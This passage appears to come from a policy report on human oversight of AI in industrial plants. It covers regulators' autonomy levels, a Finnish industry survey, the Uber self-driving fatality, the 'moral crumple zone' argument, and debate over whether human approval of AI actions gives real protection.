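The commission did not rule out any level, but said higher levels might need more regulatory scrutiny. Its rules at the time required a licensed operator to be at a power reactor's controls whenever the reactor was running. An AI at the fourth level, which would not rely on an operator, would therefore still have had to work alongside one. The plan predates most of the systems now available, and it describes how the regulator would prepare for AI, not what it would approve.

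### How far companies let AI act alone

There is little evidence about actual practice. Advania, an IT services company, surveyed the market for industrial networks in Finland, and ETN, a Finnish technology outlet, reported the results. Companies use AI to help monitor these networks, identify problems and plan changes, but want people to make the decisions. Timo Lindfors, who runs Advania's network business, knew of no industrial site in Finland where AI changed the network's operation without human approval.

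The survey covers the data networks that connect industrial equipment, so it provides little evidence about AI that controls valves or generators. The report doesn't give percentages or the number of respondents, and Advania, which sells network services, has an interest in selling automation. However, that interest gave it little reason to understate how much automation customers were using.

According to Lindfors, companies want the AI to explain what it proposes to do, why, and with what risks. Staff then make the change themselves or let the AI carry it out (action on approval). Some sites already require a second expert to check changes that a person proposes, and Lindfors thinks AI needs similar control. He also wants the AI, before it makes each change, to present a plan for undoing it. That is reasonable for network settings, but operators often cannot undo the physical effects of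 a wrong command in a plant.

He expects companies to start by giving AI tasks whose consequences they can contain, and to loosen the limits as it proves reliable. But routine success is weak evidence about rare failures. If an AI made 1,000 independent changes without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A company could learn even less from that record about how the AI would behave during an emergency.

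AI adoption in the United States looks less cautious. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of US infrastructure, and that companies are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. This is consistent with the Finnish findings, because a plant can depend heavily on an AI that only gives advice. If operators can no longer run the plant without that advice, their right to reject it offers little protection.

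### Who takes the blame

Requiring a human overseer could also do harm by leaving someone to take the blame for a system they could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Two of her examples are Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes and less on the systems that had misled them.

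In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone. US crash investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety management and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, but her job was to watch a system that rarely required intervention, and people do this badly.

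In a 2022 review of 41 oversight policies, Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies expect. The rules can then make a flawed system look acceptable and shift responsibility for its failures to the overseer. Sterz and colleagues report that Green wants institutions to provide evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. His examples come from government decisions, where overseers usually have far more time than a control-room operator, so the problem could be worse in a control room.

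Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but reply that the evidence is mixed, since people sometimes catch a machine's errors and researchers have learned more about which designs help them. In their account, three of the four conditions for an effective overseer (power, knowledge and self-control) also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An operator with a broken stop button or a false reading is therefore not morally responsible for failing to prevent the harm, even if the job description assigns that responsibility.

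IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, points out that if an AI causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the supplier's instructions. A court or an employer could therefore clear an operator who followed workable instructions, but could also fault one who failed to follow impractical ones, such as checking six readings in a minute.

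After the Buncefield explosion, prosecutors charged companies rather than control-room staff, and in 2010 a court fined five of them. They included the company that ran the site, the contractor responsible for the tank gauges and the maker of the high-level switch. British safety law already placed duties on these companies, so prosecutors did not have to show that an operator had made a mistake. The EU's AI Act also places duties on suppliers of AI systems and the organisations that use them, but it has not yet been tested in a comparable accident.

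Before a plant lets an AI act with operators' approval, it could apply Green's remedy by using simulator sessions to test how well its operators oversee the AI, as well as to train them. If they cannot tell right proposals from wrong ones in the time available, requiring their approval would put their sign-off on record but would not add protection.
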